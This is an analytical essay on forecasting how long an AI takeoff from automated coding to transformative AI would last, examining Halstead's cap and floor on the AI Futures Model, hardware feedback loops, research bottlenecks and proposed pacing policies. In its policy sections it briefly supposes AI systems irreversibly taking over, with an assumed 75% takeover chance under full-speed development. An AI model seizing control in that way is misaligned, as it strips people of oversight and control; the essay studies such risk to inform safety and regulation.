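A three-month delay, similar to the time needed to train a new model, removes the singularity but postpones the hundredfold gain by less than a year. A two-year delay, closer to the time a new chip takes to reach customers in large numbers, postpones the gain by more than four years.

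Delays would lengthen the six-year result by an amount that depends on what drives the acceleration. The simulation fully automates software research, so much of the feedback may pass through the faster software loop. If software returns are high enough to sustain an acceleration alone, six years might be only slightly too short. But the true figure could be several years longer if the acceleration depends on hardware and the wider economy, and hardware automation matters most to the forecast in that case.

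The six years to a singularity also don't measure the time from AC to TED-AI. The simulation assumes that AI has already automated software research, so it starts nearer to SAR than to AC. AI could qualify as TED-AI well before growth became extreme, or afterwards if expertise in other fields required data that faster research couldn't provide.

### How likely is each loop to accelerate?

Forethought used these estimates of r to set odds that AI progress would accelerate, meaning that each advance of a given size, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take less time than the one before. It also gave odds for each loop on its own.

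| Feedback loop | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

Chip production gets the highest odds, although it would be automated last. If robots could do all the work of building chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots could build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots would then raise r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

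Forethought puts the combined odds at 75% for software and chip technology, and 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough alone would be about 83% for the first two and about 97% for all three. Two loops that were each too weak might also succeed together, which would raise those odds further. Forethought chooses lower figures because the same discovery could weaken several loops at once. For example, if extra computing power stopped making AI much more intelligent, better chips and more chips would both be less useful. If extra intelligence didn't help much with research, all three loops would be weaker.

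Forethought published these odds in March 2025 as a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods. Even if the odds are right, we can't infer from them how long a takeoff would last. Forethought's historical example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. Later doublings took 660 years, then 140, then 60, and the one that ended in 2000 took 40. Population growth accelerated for most of two thousand years and was still slow by the standards of AI forecasts. Chip production would start out growing much faster. But if the first round of new factories takes three to five years, a five-year takeoff could be over before the second round makes any difference.

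## How does a maximum length change the forecast?

The models that include hardware measure takeoff between other milestones, so their results can't be used directly to correct the time from AC to TED-AI. In August 2026, Halstead made a much simpler correction: he left the AI Futures Model as it was, with AI speeding up only software, and changed its output dates.

### Halstead's procedure

In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead gives each simulation run a maximum takeoff length, or cap. The cap is two years, five years, ten years or none, each with a probability of 1/4. If a run takes longer than its cap to get from AC to TED-AI, Halstead moves TED-AI earlier, to the date of AC plus the cap. The cap stands in for automated hardware research and for "any sort of unprecedented speedup in compute production" during a takeoff.

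Suppose a model run reaches AC in July 2030 and, without a maximum length, TED-AI in July 2042. With a maximum, the run's new TED-AI date depends only on the maximum length drawn for it.

| Maximum drawn | TED-AI arrives | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | July 2032 | 2 years |
| 5 years | July 2035 | 5 years |
| 10 years | July 2040 | 10 years |
| None | July 2042 | 12 years |

If the run had taken eighteen months, all four draws would have left it alone.

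Halstead also gave each run a 1/4 chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months, so a six-week takeoff in those runs becomes a six-month one. He then gave some runs more weight than others so that the AC dates matched his own forecast for AC.

The cap changes a date after the simulation has finished, without giving the simulated company more chips or speeding up its research. In the example, if SAR would have arrived in 2036 and the run draws a maximum of two years, a forecaster also has to move SAR at least four years earlier to keep the milestones in order.

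### From a random maximum to new odds

A capped takeoff lasts more than t years only if the original takeoff lasted more than t years and the maximum is also more than t. The draw doesn't depend on anything else in the run, so the two probabilities multiply:

P(capped takeoff > t) = P(original takeoff > t) × P(maximum > t)

Three of the four draws (five years, ten years and no maximum) allow a takeoff longer than three years, so the cap multiplies the chance of exceeding three years by 3/4. For any other length, the multiplier is likewise the share of draws that allow a longer takeoff.

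| Length t | Draws that allow a longer takeoff | Multiplier for the chance of exceeding t |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | All four | 1 |
| From 2 to just under 5 years | 5 years, 10 years, none | 3/4 |
| From 5 to just under 10 years | 10 years, none | 1/2 |
| 10 years or more | None | 1/4 |

To see what this does to a whole forecast, take 1,000 invented runs.

| Takeoff length | Runs before the cap | Runs after the cap |
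|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 400 | 400 |
| Exactly 2 years | 0 | 150 |
| Between 2 and 5 years | 200 | 150 |
| Exactly 5 years | 0 | 100 |
| Between 5 and 10 years | 160 | 80 |
| Exactly 10 years | 0 | 60 |
| Over 10 years | 240 | 60 |

Before the cap, 600 runs last more than two years. A quarter of them get the two-year maximum, so 150 runs now last exactly two years. Likewise, a quarter of the 400 runs longer than five years now last exactly five, and a quarter of the 240 longer than ten now last exactly ten. Almost a third of all runs therefore have one of three lengths that Halstead picked.

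These lumps are a by-product of the method, and nobody expects real takeoffs to bunch up like that. They are hard to see in a chart of TED-AI dates because the runs reach AC at different times. The TED-AI dates in the two-year lump are therefore spread out, even though each is two years after its run's AC date.

The lumps affect how we should read the summary figures. After the cap, 200 of the 1,000 runs last more than five years, but 300 last five years or more, because 100 last exactly five years. That difference in wording wouldn't matter in most forecasts, but here it raises the count by half.

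The cap also changes the median, which was between two and five years without it. With the cap, 400 runs are shorter than two years and 550 are no longer than two, so the median is exactly two years. The 90th percentile is exactly ten years, since 880 runs are shorter than ten and 940 are no longer than ten. Both figures are now values on Halstead's list.

The capped median is exactly two years whenever between a third and a half of the original takeoffs finish within two years. If a third do, the cap moves a quarter of the longer ones to two years. Those are a sixth of all takeoffs, which brings the total to a half. New evidence could therefore raise the share of original takeoffs that finish within two years from 35% to 49% without changing the median. The chance of finishing within one year or three years is more informative than the median for comparing capped forecasts.

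### The floor on very short takeoffs

Halstead added the floor because of what he calls unknown serial bottlenecks, which are steps that must happen one after another, so a company can't speed them up by running more AIs in parallel. Real AI research has many more steps and interacting stages than the model. His example is the time needed to retrain models, which the group left out until recently, and there may be other delays it hasn't thought of.

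For any time shorter than six months, the floor reduces the chance of finishing within that time to 3/4 of its original value. If 16% of takeoffs last less than six months without the floor, 12% do with it, and the other 4% last exactly six months. The floor doesn't change the chance of finishing within a year. The forecaster can apply the maximum and the floor in either order, because every maximum is longer than six months.

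The floor can add no more than six months to a takeoff, while the cap can remove decades. The floor barely changes the average length, but it might matter more to the people who have to respond. Safety researchers could test a new generation of AI in six months but probably not in six weeks. The floor leaves three-quarters of the very fast takeoffs unchanged, though, so including it amounts to fairly mild doubt that takeoffs could be that fast.

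### Reweighting by the date of AC

With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. His full forecast, published by Lifland and colleagues, gives AC a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by January 2029 and 90% by January 2050.

A simplified version with three groups of runs shows how the reweighting works. We can treat "nearly 90%" as 90%.

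| When the run reaches AC | Share of runs in the model | Share in Halstead's forecast | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| January 2030 to January 2035 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| After January 2035 | 10% | 20% | 2 |

Each late run now counts twice. This reweighting keeps each run's AC date and takeoff length together. Halstead could instead have drawn an AC date from his own forecast and a takeoff length separately from the model, but that would have lost any connection between the date and the length.

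That connection makes takeoffs somewhat longer in his forecast, because late runs in the model tend to have slower takeoffs. Suppose that, before the cap, 20% of the early group's takeoffs last more than five years, 30% of the middle group's and 50% of the late group's. The overall share is 25% without the new weights and 28% with them. The cap halves both figures, to 12.5% and 14%, so in this example the reweighting undoes only a small part of the cap's effect.

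If Kokotajlo is right to suspect that late takeoffs would be extremely fast, giving more weight to late runs should shorten the forecast takeoff rather than lengthen it. The reweighting preserves the model's relationship between when a takeoff happens and how fast it is, even if that relationship is wrong.

The cap also sets a minimum probability that TED-AI arrives by a given date. Halstead gives AC an 80% chance of arriving by January 2035, and three-quarters of the runs have a maximum of ten years or less. His forecast must therefore give TED-AI at least a 60% chance (80% × 3/4) of arriving by January 2045, even if the rest of the model implied that every takeoff would last a century.

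### Is one in four "quite unlikely"?

Halstead expected hardware automation to make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely", but the cap on length only halves the chance of exceeding five years. How unlikely such takeoffs become depends on how common they were without the cap.

Lifland's December 2025 results are a useful illustration because the AI Futures Project published several percentages both with and without his adjustments. They aren't a direct test, because they cover the period from AC to ASI, while the cap applies to TED-AI, and they use Lifland's parameters instead of Halstead's. The table's last column also draws on Lifland's interview with AXRP.

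| AC to ASI | Model alone | Model with Halstead's cap | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 57% | 60% |
| Over 5 years | About 50% | About 25% | 20–40% |
| Over 10 years | 50% at most | 12.5% at most | About 20% |
| Median | About 5 years | About 2 years | 2 years |

The cap reduces the chance of taking longer than three years from 57% to 43% (57% × 3/4), which leaves a 57% chance of taking three years or less. The two figures swap places by coincidence.

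The capped median is about two years because between 26% and 43% of the runs finish within two years. If the true share is above a third, the median is exactly two years.

In these runs, a quarter of takeoffs still last more than five years, and 37.5% last at least five years, counting the lump at exactly five years. Few people would call a one-in-four chance quite unlikely. The cap would lower the chance of exceeding five years to 10% only if no more than 20% of the original takeoffs lasted that long.

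Takeoffs longer than five years may be closer to "quite unlikely" in Halstead's own runs than in Lifland's. Halstead's median estimates for AI research taste are higher, which makes takeoffs faster, and TED-AI comes before ASI. If 30% of his original takeoffs lasted more than five years, 15% still would after the cap, and "quite unlikely" would be a fair description.

The cap may also be more cautious than Halstead's sentence. A quarter of the runs get no correction for hardware, and another quarter can last up to ten years. That makes sense if he expects hardware automation to rule out most long takeoffs but isn't sure. His forecast would then combine what he expects with the chance that he is wrong.

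The match between 57% and Lifland's 60% is weak support for the method, because only the two-year draws affect the chance of finishing within three years. If the shortest maximum had been four years, that chance would have stayed at 43%. Lifland's forecast also differs from the capped one for very short and very long takeoffs. He raised the chance of a takeoff under one year, which the cap can't change, and he leaves about a 20% chance of one longer than ten years, compared with at most 12.5% under the cap.

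### How Lifland and Kokotajlo shorten their takeoffs

Halstead's rule is one that anybody could apply to a set of runs. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust the probabilities by judgement.

Lifland's main reason is the same as Halstead's. In December he thought a year might be enough for automated hardware work to make a substantial difference, despite its longer delays. He applied this mostly to runs without a taste-only singularity, where he expected hardware and the wider economy to make ASI more likely to still arrive within three years. A footnote to the same update says the model underestimates the chance of takeoffs shorter than ten years because it leaves out this growth in compute.

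He also considered the model's unknown mistakes, which led him to push his forecast for the date of AC later. He believes they would probably make takeoff slower too, but he found the reasons to expect a faster one stronger. Halstead accounts for the two considerations separately, with a floor for unknown delays and a cap for hardware. In August, Lifland again shortened the model's takeoffs, still mainly because of hardware and the wider economy.

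Kokotajlo said in December that his thinking was much like Lifland's, except that their parameters differed. He moved some of the model's probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones, and said he had "just eyeballed" the resulting distribution. His median time from AC to ASI was a year and a half. In August he again adjusted the model's takeoff to be faster, for the same reasons.

He also said that he trusted the model less for takeoff speeds than for the date of AC. He expected little evidence about takeoff in the following year, and thought that disagreements about how to model it mattered more than the parameter values. Among other things, he wanted to examine whether serial delays, and not just a shortage of experiment compute, would hold research back. Halstead's floor is a rough answer to that question.

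All three therefore think hardware automation makes long takeoffs less likely than the model predicts. They work together and start from the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### Choosing runs by their speed

METR's November report implied that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. For their newest forecasts, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model and its parameter ranges but changed how they selected runs, using only those that matched this acceleration.

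Filtering is an extreme kind of reweighting that gives runs matching the evidence a weight of one and all others zero. The filter uses evidence about how fast AI is speeding up research, whereas Halstead's reweighting in August used evidence about when AC will arrive. A run that passes the filter probably has strong feedback from automation, so it is likely to have a fast takeoff.

In the filtered runs, the median date for SAR is February 2027. It is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. In runs that match only the November figure, AI's contribution tends to grow faster than the two estimates together imply.

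The filter leaves very few of the August runs. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, which gave the fastest progress, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues have several possible explanations for the miss but no firm conclusion. If the cause is the model's structure rather than its parameters, the takeoff lengths in the surviving runs could also be wrong.

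If TED-AI follows AC within a year or so in most of these runs, a maximum of two years or more will change little, and the six-month floor will matter more than the cap. The cap still matters for the slower part of the forecast, which gives a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI won't arrive before 2028. Filtering the runs doesn't add hardware automation to the model, so any slow runs that remain still leave it out.

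### A maximum compared with a gradual speed-up

Automated hardware work would speed up a takeoff gradually, as more and better chips arrived. But a maximum length has no effect until the run reaches it, and then the takeoff ends at once. The earlier example of a hypothetical company whose pace of progress doubles two years after AC gives a simple gradual rule to compare with the maximum.

| Original takeoff | With the gradual speed-up | Possible lengths with the cap | Average with the cap |
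|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.5 years | 2 or 3 years | 2.75 years |
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 2 or 5 years | 4.25 years |
| 8 years | 5 years | 2, 5 or 8 years | 5.75 years |
| 20 years | 11 years | 2, 5, 10 or 20 years | 9.25 years |
| 100 years | 51 years | 2, 5, 10 or 100 years | 29.25 years |

The cap and the gradual rule give surprisingly similar averages for takeoffs of up to about 20 years. We could therefore treat the cap as a crude way to represent uncertainty about how much hardware automation will help, with the gradual rule somewhere in the middle of the possibilities. For the longest takeoffs, the cap is much more severe than the gradual rule.

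The two methods still give different numbers of long takeoffs. Under the gradual rule, a takeoff lasts more than five years only if it would originally have lasted more than eight. In the invented forecast, that includes all 240 runs longer than ten years, plus 64 of the runs between five and ten years if those are evenly spread. About 300 of the 1,000 runs would then last more than five years, compared with 200 under the cap.

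The cap also requires some very large speed-ups. At the hypothetical company, a 20-year takeoff covers 20 orders of magnitude of effective compute at one per year. If the speed-up started two years after AC, the company would have to cover the last 18 in eight years to finish in ten, which is a little over twice the original pace. Finishing in five years would take six times the original pace. To finish in two years, the company would need ten times the original pace from the day AC arrived.

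I find the two-year maximum hard to justify by hardware automation alone. With today's delays, a new generation of chips twice as good as expected would raise total computing power by only about a third within two years of AC. A takeoff that would otherwise last 20 years would need a far larger increase to finish in two. The two-year draws make more sense as an allowance for other factors the model may have missed, such as a switch to research that needs less compute.

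Unlike the gradual rule, the cap can also discard information about how slow a run was. If the cap drawn is five years, takeoffs that would otherwise have lasted 11 and 60 years both last five, even if the second company had much further to go.

### Slow runs may be slow at hardware too

In Halstead's draw, a company whose AI develops research taste slowly is as likely to get a two-year maximum as one whose AI develops it quickly. This leaves out the possibility that an AI with poor research taste is also poor at chip research.

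The invented forecast shows how much this could matter. Half of the 1,000 runs draw a maximum of two or five years. Without a maximum, 400 runs would last more than five years. Because the draws are independent, 200 of those 400 get a short maximum, and the other 200 still last more than five years. Suppose instead that only 100 of the 400 get a short maximum, and the remaining 400 short maximums go to faster runs, which they shorten little or not at all. The four possible maximums are still equally common overall, but 300 runs now last more than five years.

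The 20% figure assumes that a run's maximum is independent of how long the run would otherwise last. Without that assumption, the same four maxima can give anything from a 0% to a 40% chance of exceeding five years, depending on which runs get the short ones. The chance is 40% if all the short maxima go to the 600 faster runs, because none of the 400 slow runs then drops to five years or less. It falls to 0% if every slow run gets a short maximum.

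The connection could be reversed in some cases. If a company's AI is good at chip research but its software progress has stalled for lack of experiment compute, hardware may help most when the run is slow. A better version of the cap would distinguish between the causes of a slow run.

Some causes have little to do with chips. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post, adapts the group's November model by splitting research taste into two skills. One is judging which small-scale results will hold up at large scale. The other, which the post calls validity, is judging whether the measured gains lead to anything of real value. Companies can check the first kind of judgment by running experiments, but real value is hard to measure and may only become clear after people use the AI.

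In the November model, AI taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If validity improves by only half a standard deviation instead, TED-AI arrives 20 months later in ronbodkin's version, in February 2029 rather than June 2027, with the same projected compute growth. The slower rate is an assumption. More chips might not remove this delay, since the AI would still need feedback from the real world. Halstead's cap shortens a long takeoff whether it is caused by a lack of chips or a lack of feedback.

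The same post treats a fixed compute projection as reasonable over about two years, barring a market crash. That is consistent with the cap not changing takeoffs shorter than two years.

### Why two, five and ten?

Halstead chose the four values and their equal probabilities by judgement, rather than deriving them from factory construction times or the returns to chip research. Small changes to the list can change the forecast a lot, especially near one of the maxima.

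| Equally likely maxima | Invented runs over 5 years | Invented runs over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 400 | 240 |
| 2, 5, 10 years or none | 200 | 60 |
| 3, 6, 12 years or none | 300 | 120 |
| 2, 5 or 10 years | 133 | 0 |

Raising the maximum lengths from two, five and ten years to three, six and twelve increases the number of runs in which takeoff lasts more than five years from 200 to 300, and doubles the chance of a takeoff longer than ten years. The forecast changes this much even though present evidence offers little basis for choosing a five-year maximum over a six-year one. With the original maxima, removing the option of no maximum makes takeoffs longer than ten years impossible.

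A continuous range of maxima would remove the lumps and make the forecast less sensitive to any one value. The range would still be a judgement about takeoff length, which the forecast is supposed to estimate. Forecasters could instead give each run a date for automating chip research, a delay before the new chips arrive and a size for their effect on compute, all tied to how capable the AI is in that run. Those inputs would also be uncertain, but unlike a five-year maximum, they could be compared with the performance of new chips and the time companies take to build factories.

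## Could a takeoff still last more than five years?

Halstead's cap still allows some takeoffs to last more than five years, but only if AI progress is held back by something that better chips couldn't fix in time.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that software progress now halves the compute needed to train a given model every 4.5 months. If that pace continued for five years after AC without accelerating, software would become about 10,000 times as efficient. A takeoff can therefore last more than five years only if the gap between AC and TED-AI is larger than that, if software progress becomes slower than it is today, or if TED-AI requires something that effective compute doesn't provide.

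### Tasks that only people can do

If every step of a job is necessary, speeding up most of them helps only until the remaining steps take up all the time. The economists Jones and Tonetti call these slow steps weak links. They argue that even when machines do most of the work in an economy and keep getting better at it, the tasks left to people limit total output.

Suppose a research project has ten tasks that each take a team one month. If AI does nine of them instantly, the project takes one month instead of ten. Making the AI faster at those nine tasks won't shorten the project further unless AI also takes over some of the tenth.

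Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for this ceiling in AI research. If h is the share of tasks that only people can do, research can run at most this many times as fast as it would with people alone:

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

The parameter σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. When σ is zero, the extra work doesn't help at all, as in the ten-task project. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61.

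| Share of tasks only people can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 5.9× |
| 10% | 10× | 370× |
| 1% | 100× | 130,000× |

A company would need unlimited compute to reach these ceilings, so actual research would be slower.

The best reply to the weak-links argument is that the human share will shrink. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans. Since 2023, that length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work people still do. At that rate, the human share would fall from 50% to a little over 1% in under 18 months. Even if σ were zero, the ceiling would rise from 2 to about 76.

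Tadepalli also runs simulations to test whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of them. In about 15%, AI takes over the remaining human tasks too slowly, which is the weak-links problem. In about 44%, AI's efficiency (how much research it does per unit of compute) improves too slowly, and some simulations have both problems. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

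Automating hardware research would help with the more common of the two problems, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers. It would help less with weak links, although larger training runs have contributed to the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete.

The reply relies on a measurement that may not cover the tasks that matter. Tadepalli derives the 60% figure from 96 tasks with known human completion times, and assumes that the same pattern continues for much longer tasks. If the last few research tasks are difficult for some reason other than their length, the trend is of little use for predicting when AI will do them. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. Davidson and colleagues also found that fast automation can overcome weak links in theory, but whether it will be fast enough is still unknown.

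### Dividing research among millions of AIs

A company that had automated AI research could run far more AI researchers than the thousands of people that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers, if expert-level AIs cost about as much to run as today's models.

It isn't clear how much of that workforce a company could use. In a factory, doubling all the workers and machines at least doubles output, because the second half can do the same thing as the first. But two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models understate this problem. They allow for some duplicated effort but still assume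 that, with enough researchers, technology could advance at any speed.

Trammell's counterexample is doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI research has similar limits, since parts of an experiment have to wait for earlier parts to finish, and researchers have to combine their findings and avoid repeating each other's work. A company couldn't skip this research by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible 10-trillion-parameter models, and storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

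Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a company can use at once. Better tools for coordinating AIs, such as Anthropic's agent teams, raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If it lags behind the workforce but rises faster than technology as a whole improves, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises more slowly than technology improves, automation may speed up research without causing it to accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't estimate which of these is right and says the question has "barely been studied". Researchers could study it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

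Unlike new human researchers, new AI copies start with the knowledge of existing ones, and they can share code and results without years of training. Full automation might therefore greatly raise the limit on useful parallel work in one jump. AIs can also develop better research taste, which doesn't require a larger workforce. Most of the acceleration after AC in the AI Futures Model comes from taste, so limits on parallel work matter less in that model than in one that only counts researchers. However, copies of one model tend to overlook the same things.

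How long a takeoff lasts depends on how low the ceiling on research speed is. Suppose that TED-AI is ten years of progress away from AC at the pre-AC pace. If coordination problems stop research from running more than ten times as fast, the takeoff still takes only about a year. It lasts more than five years only if research stays below twice its old speed. Limits on parallel work are therefore a good reason to doubt infinite growth, but a weaker reason to expect a five-year takeoff unless the gap between AC and TED-AI is very large. Hardware research could relax these limits somewhat, because faster chips, unlike more chips, shorten the steps that have to happen in sequence.

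### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Chan and colleagues, who include people at OpenAI and Anthropic, also review the evidence on returns to software research (r). They cite Ho and Whitfill, who estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research, above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. The estimates are uncertain, and in two of the three fields the 90% interval includes values below 1.

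Using the average of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress would be ten times today's pace and software would be about 360 times as efficient.

The same equation gives very different results for lower values of r. In this table, the first doubling always takes 4.5 months, and each doubling of efficiency roughly halves the growth that the same research effort produces.

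| Returns to software research (r) | Time for software to become 360 times as efficient |
|---|---|
| 1.39 (the average estimate) | 1 year 5 months |
| 1.0 | 3 years 2 months |
| 0.8 | 5 years 8 months |
| 0.6 | 11 years 3 months |

If r is only slightly below 1, a takeoff could easily last more than five years without help from hardware. But r is hard to measure. The estimates may be too high, because some of the apparent software progress may have come from more chips, or too low, because most leave out gains from better tools and from further training after the main run. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field.

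The average estimate implies that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, which looks suspicious because some of them would probably duplicate each other's work. In Tadepalli's model, doubling research effort can at most double the pace. If we apply that limit and leave everything else unchanged, r falls from 1.39 to 0.99. This is only a rough check, because the two parameters in r should be estimated together, but it shows that changing one assumption could be enough to remove the acceleration.

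A shortage of compute for experiments could also lower r. Suppose a company has to test new ideas at 1% of the scale of its largest training run. If that run becomes ten times as large and the company's compute for experiments stays the same, it can do only a tenth as many tests. More efficient software doesn't solve this by itself, because while it reduces the compute needed for a given test, it also makes the company's best models more advanced, so tests have to be more ambitious to remain informative.

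According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. But they are unsure whether experiments need to scale this way. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in much larger models. However, they can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI researchers might find better ways to do so.

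Hardware automation would weaken the argument from scarce experiment compute more directly than any other argument for a long takeoff. More chips allow more experiments, and a takeoff of five years or more leaves time for AI-designed chips to arrive. But the company would have to use those chips for experiments. If it doubled both its experiment compute and its largest training run, each useful test would need twice as much compute, so it could run no more tests than before.

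### Fields where feedback is slow

An AI can often see quite quickly whether a change to a training method worked, but to test a new drug it has to wait for experiments on cells, animals or people. Chan and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to fast feedback that a computer can check, and expect some other fields to rely on feedback that is slower, less reliable or more expensive. They also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. In chip manufacturing and many other fields, experts have never written down much of what they know.

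These obstacles could delay the step from SAR to TED-AI for years, and more chips wouldn't make cells grow faster. Chan and colleagues accept that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields long before it is superhuman in general.

However, a TED-AI only has to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs, so it can fail at a few specialised ones. Companies can also collect data in many fields at once. For slow feedback alone to make a takeoff last more than five years, more than 5% of remote work would have to require about six rounds of experience, each lasting a year and building on the last. That could be true, since people often take a decade to become experts. But unlike human trainees, thousands of copies of an AI could work in different offices and laboratories and pool what they learned.

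### A forecaster who expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, is one of the best-known sceptics of very fast AI progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

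Erdil used to expect a much longer wait before AI transformed the economy. He and Barnett discussed the question in an earlier Epoch AI podcast, *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. According to the forum post *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil favoured 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly because Erdil believed that acting independently is a much harder problem for AI than specialised reasoning. AI has since become much better at long tasks. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023.

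Erdil's median of 2040 is a date for full automation, not a forecast of takeoff length, and it is compatible with a short takeoff that starts late. If AC arrived in 2029, full automation in 2040 would come eleven years later, but if AC arrived in 2037, the gap would be only three years. Full automation may also include physical work, which TED-AI doesn't have to do.

### Slowing down on purpose

Even if none of these technical obstacles mattered, governments could make a takeoff last longer. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

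The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests several rules the United States could adopt by itself. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Another would let companies use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. That rule would slow a fast takeoff more than a slow one, because a nine-month-old model is much further behind when progress is fast.

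The group thinks rules in the United States alone could add at most about a year to a takeoff, because China would take roughly that long to catch up if American companies stopped. Such rules could push a takeoff past five years only if it would have lasted about four years anyway. An international agreement could add years or even decades, so it could make even a short takeoff last more than five years.

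The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement of this kind, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but doesn't predict that governments will follow it.

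### What if full speed took five years?

Plan A assumes that without an agreement, AI would advance quickly enough to reach superintelligence only a year after the date of the deal. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project assumes, "for the sake of example", that going from AC to TED-AI at full speed would take 18 months, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Two papers by Gan start their calculations from this 18-month figure. A five-year takeoff would change the case for all of these proposals, though in different ways.

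If AC arrived in early 2029 and TED-AI took another five years at full speed, TED-AI would arrive in early 2034 without an agreement, about a year before Plan A's pause. Slowing down before 2035 would achieve little, and most of the extra time under the plan would come from the five-year pause.

The proposed limit on risk would have to be much stricter for a five-year takeoff. The AI Futures Project estimates that regulation could reduce the chance of a takeover from 75% to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies over 18 months. At the same monthly risk, the total over five years would be more than 80%. Keeping it at 40% would require a limit of about 0.3% a month per company.

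Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could guarantee such a limit while delaying AI by no more than a year. In the model, the company has to learn enough about safety before it reaches TED-AI. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months, even with all the company's compute devoted to it. The company has 30 months, 18 for the takeoff and 12 for the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30), no rule can guarantee both the limit and a delay of no more than a year.

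Gan also tests a policy in which the company does only safety research for a year and then follows its original development path a year late. Because its compute grows during that year, it can follow that path with a smaller share of its chips and use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, but customers get nothing until the takeoff ends.

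The table includes Gan's own results for 18 and 36 months. The last column shows the result of applying the paper's equations to 60 months, with the same limit on monthly risk as in the 36-month case.

| Full-speed takeoff | 18 months | 36 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest safety productivity at which any rule could work | 57% | 50% | About 45% |
| Month in which customers get service again | 30 | 48 | 72 |
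| Value of services lost over the first five years | 13% | 43% | 100% |

A longer takeoff makes the safety promise easier to keep, but this way of keeping it stops making commercial sense. A regulator could choose a cheaper policy if it had better evidence that safety research works. The model also assumes that compute doubles every six months, so it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. That is much harder to believe than eightfold growth in 18 months.

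*Agreements Have a Clock* is about how long two countries could sustain a joint pause. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a country that secretly broke the agreement could catch up. In Gan's main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Until month 18.9, both countries gain from paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating. If they also commit to the same safety research, the agreement can last until month 25.5.

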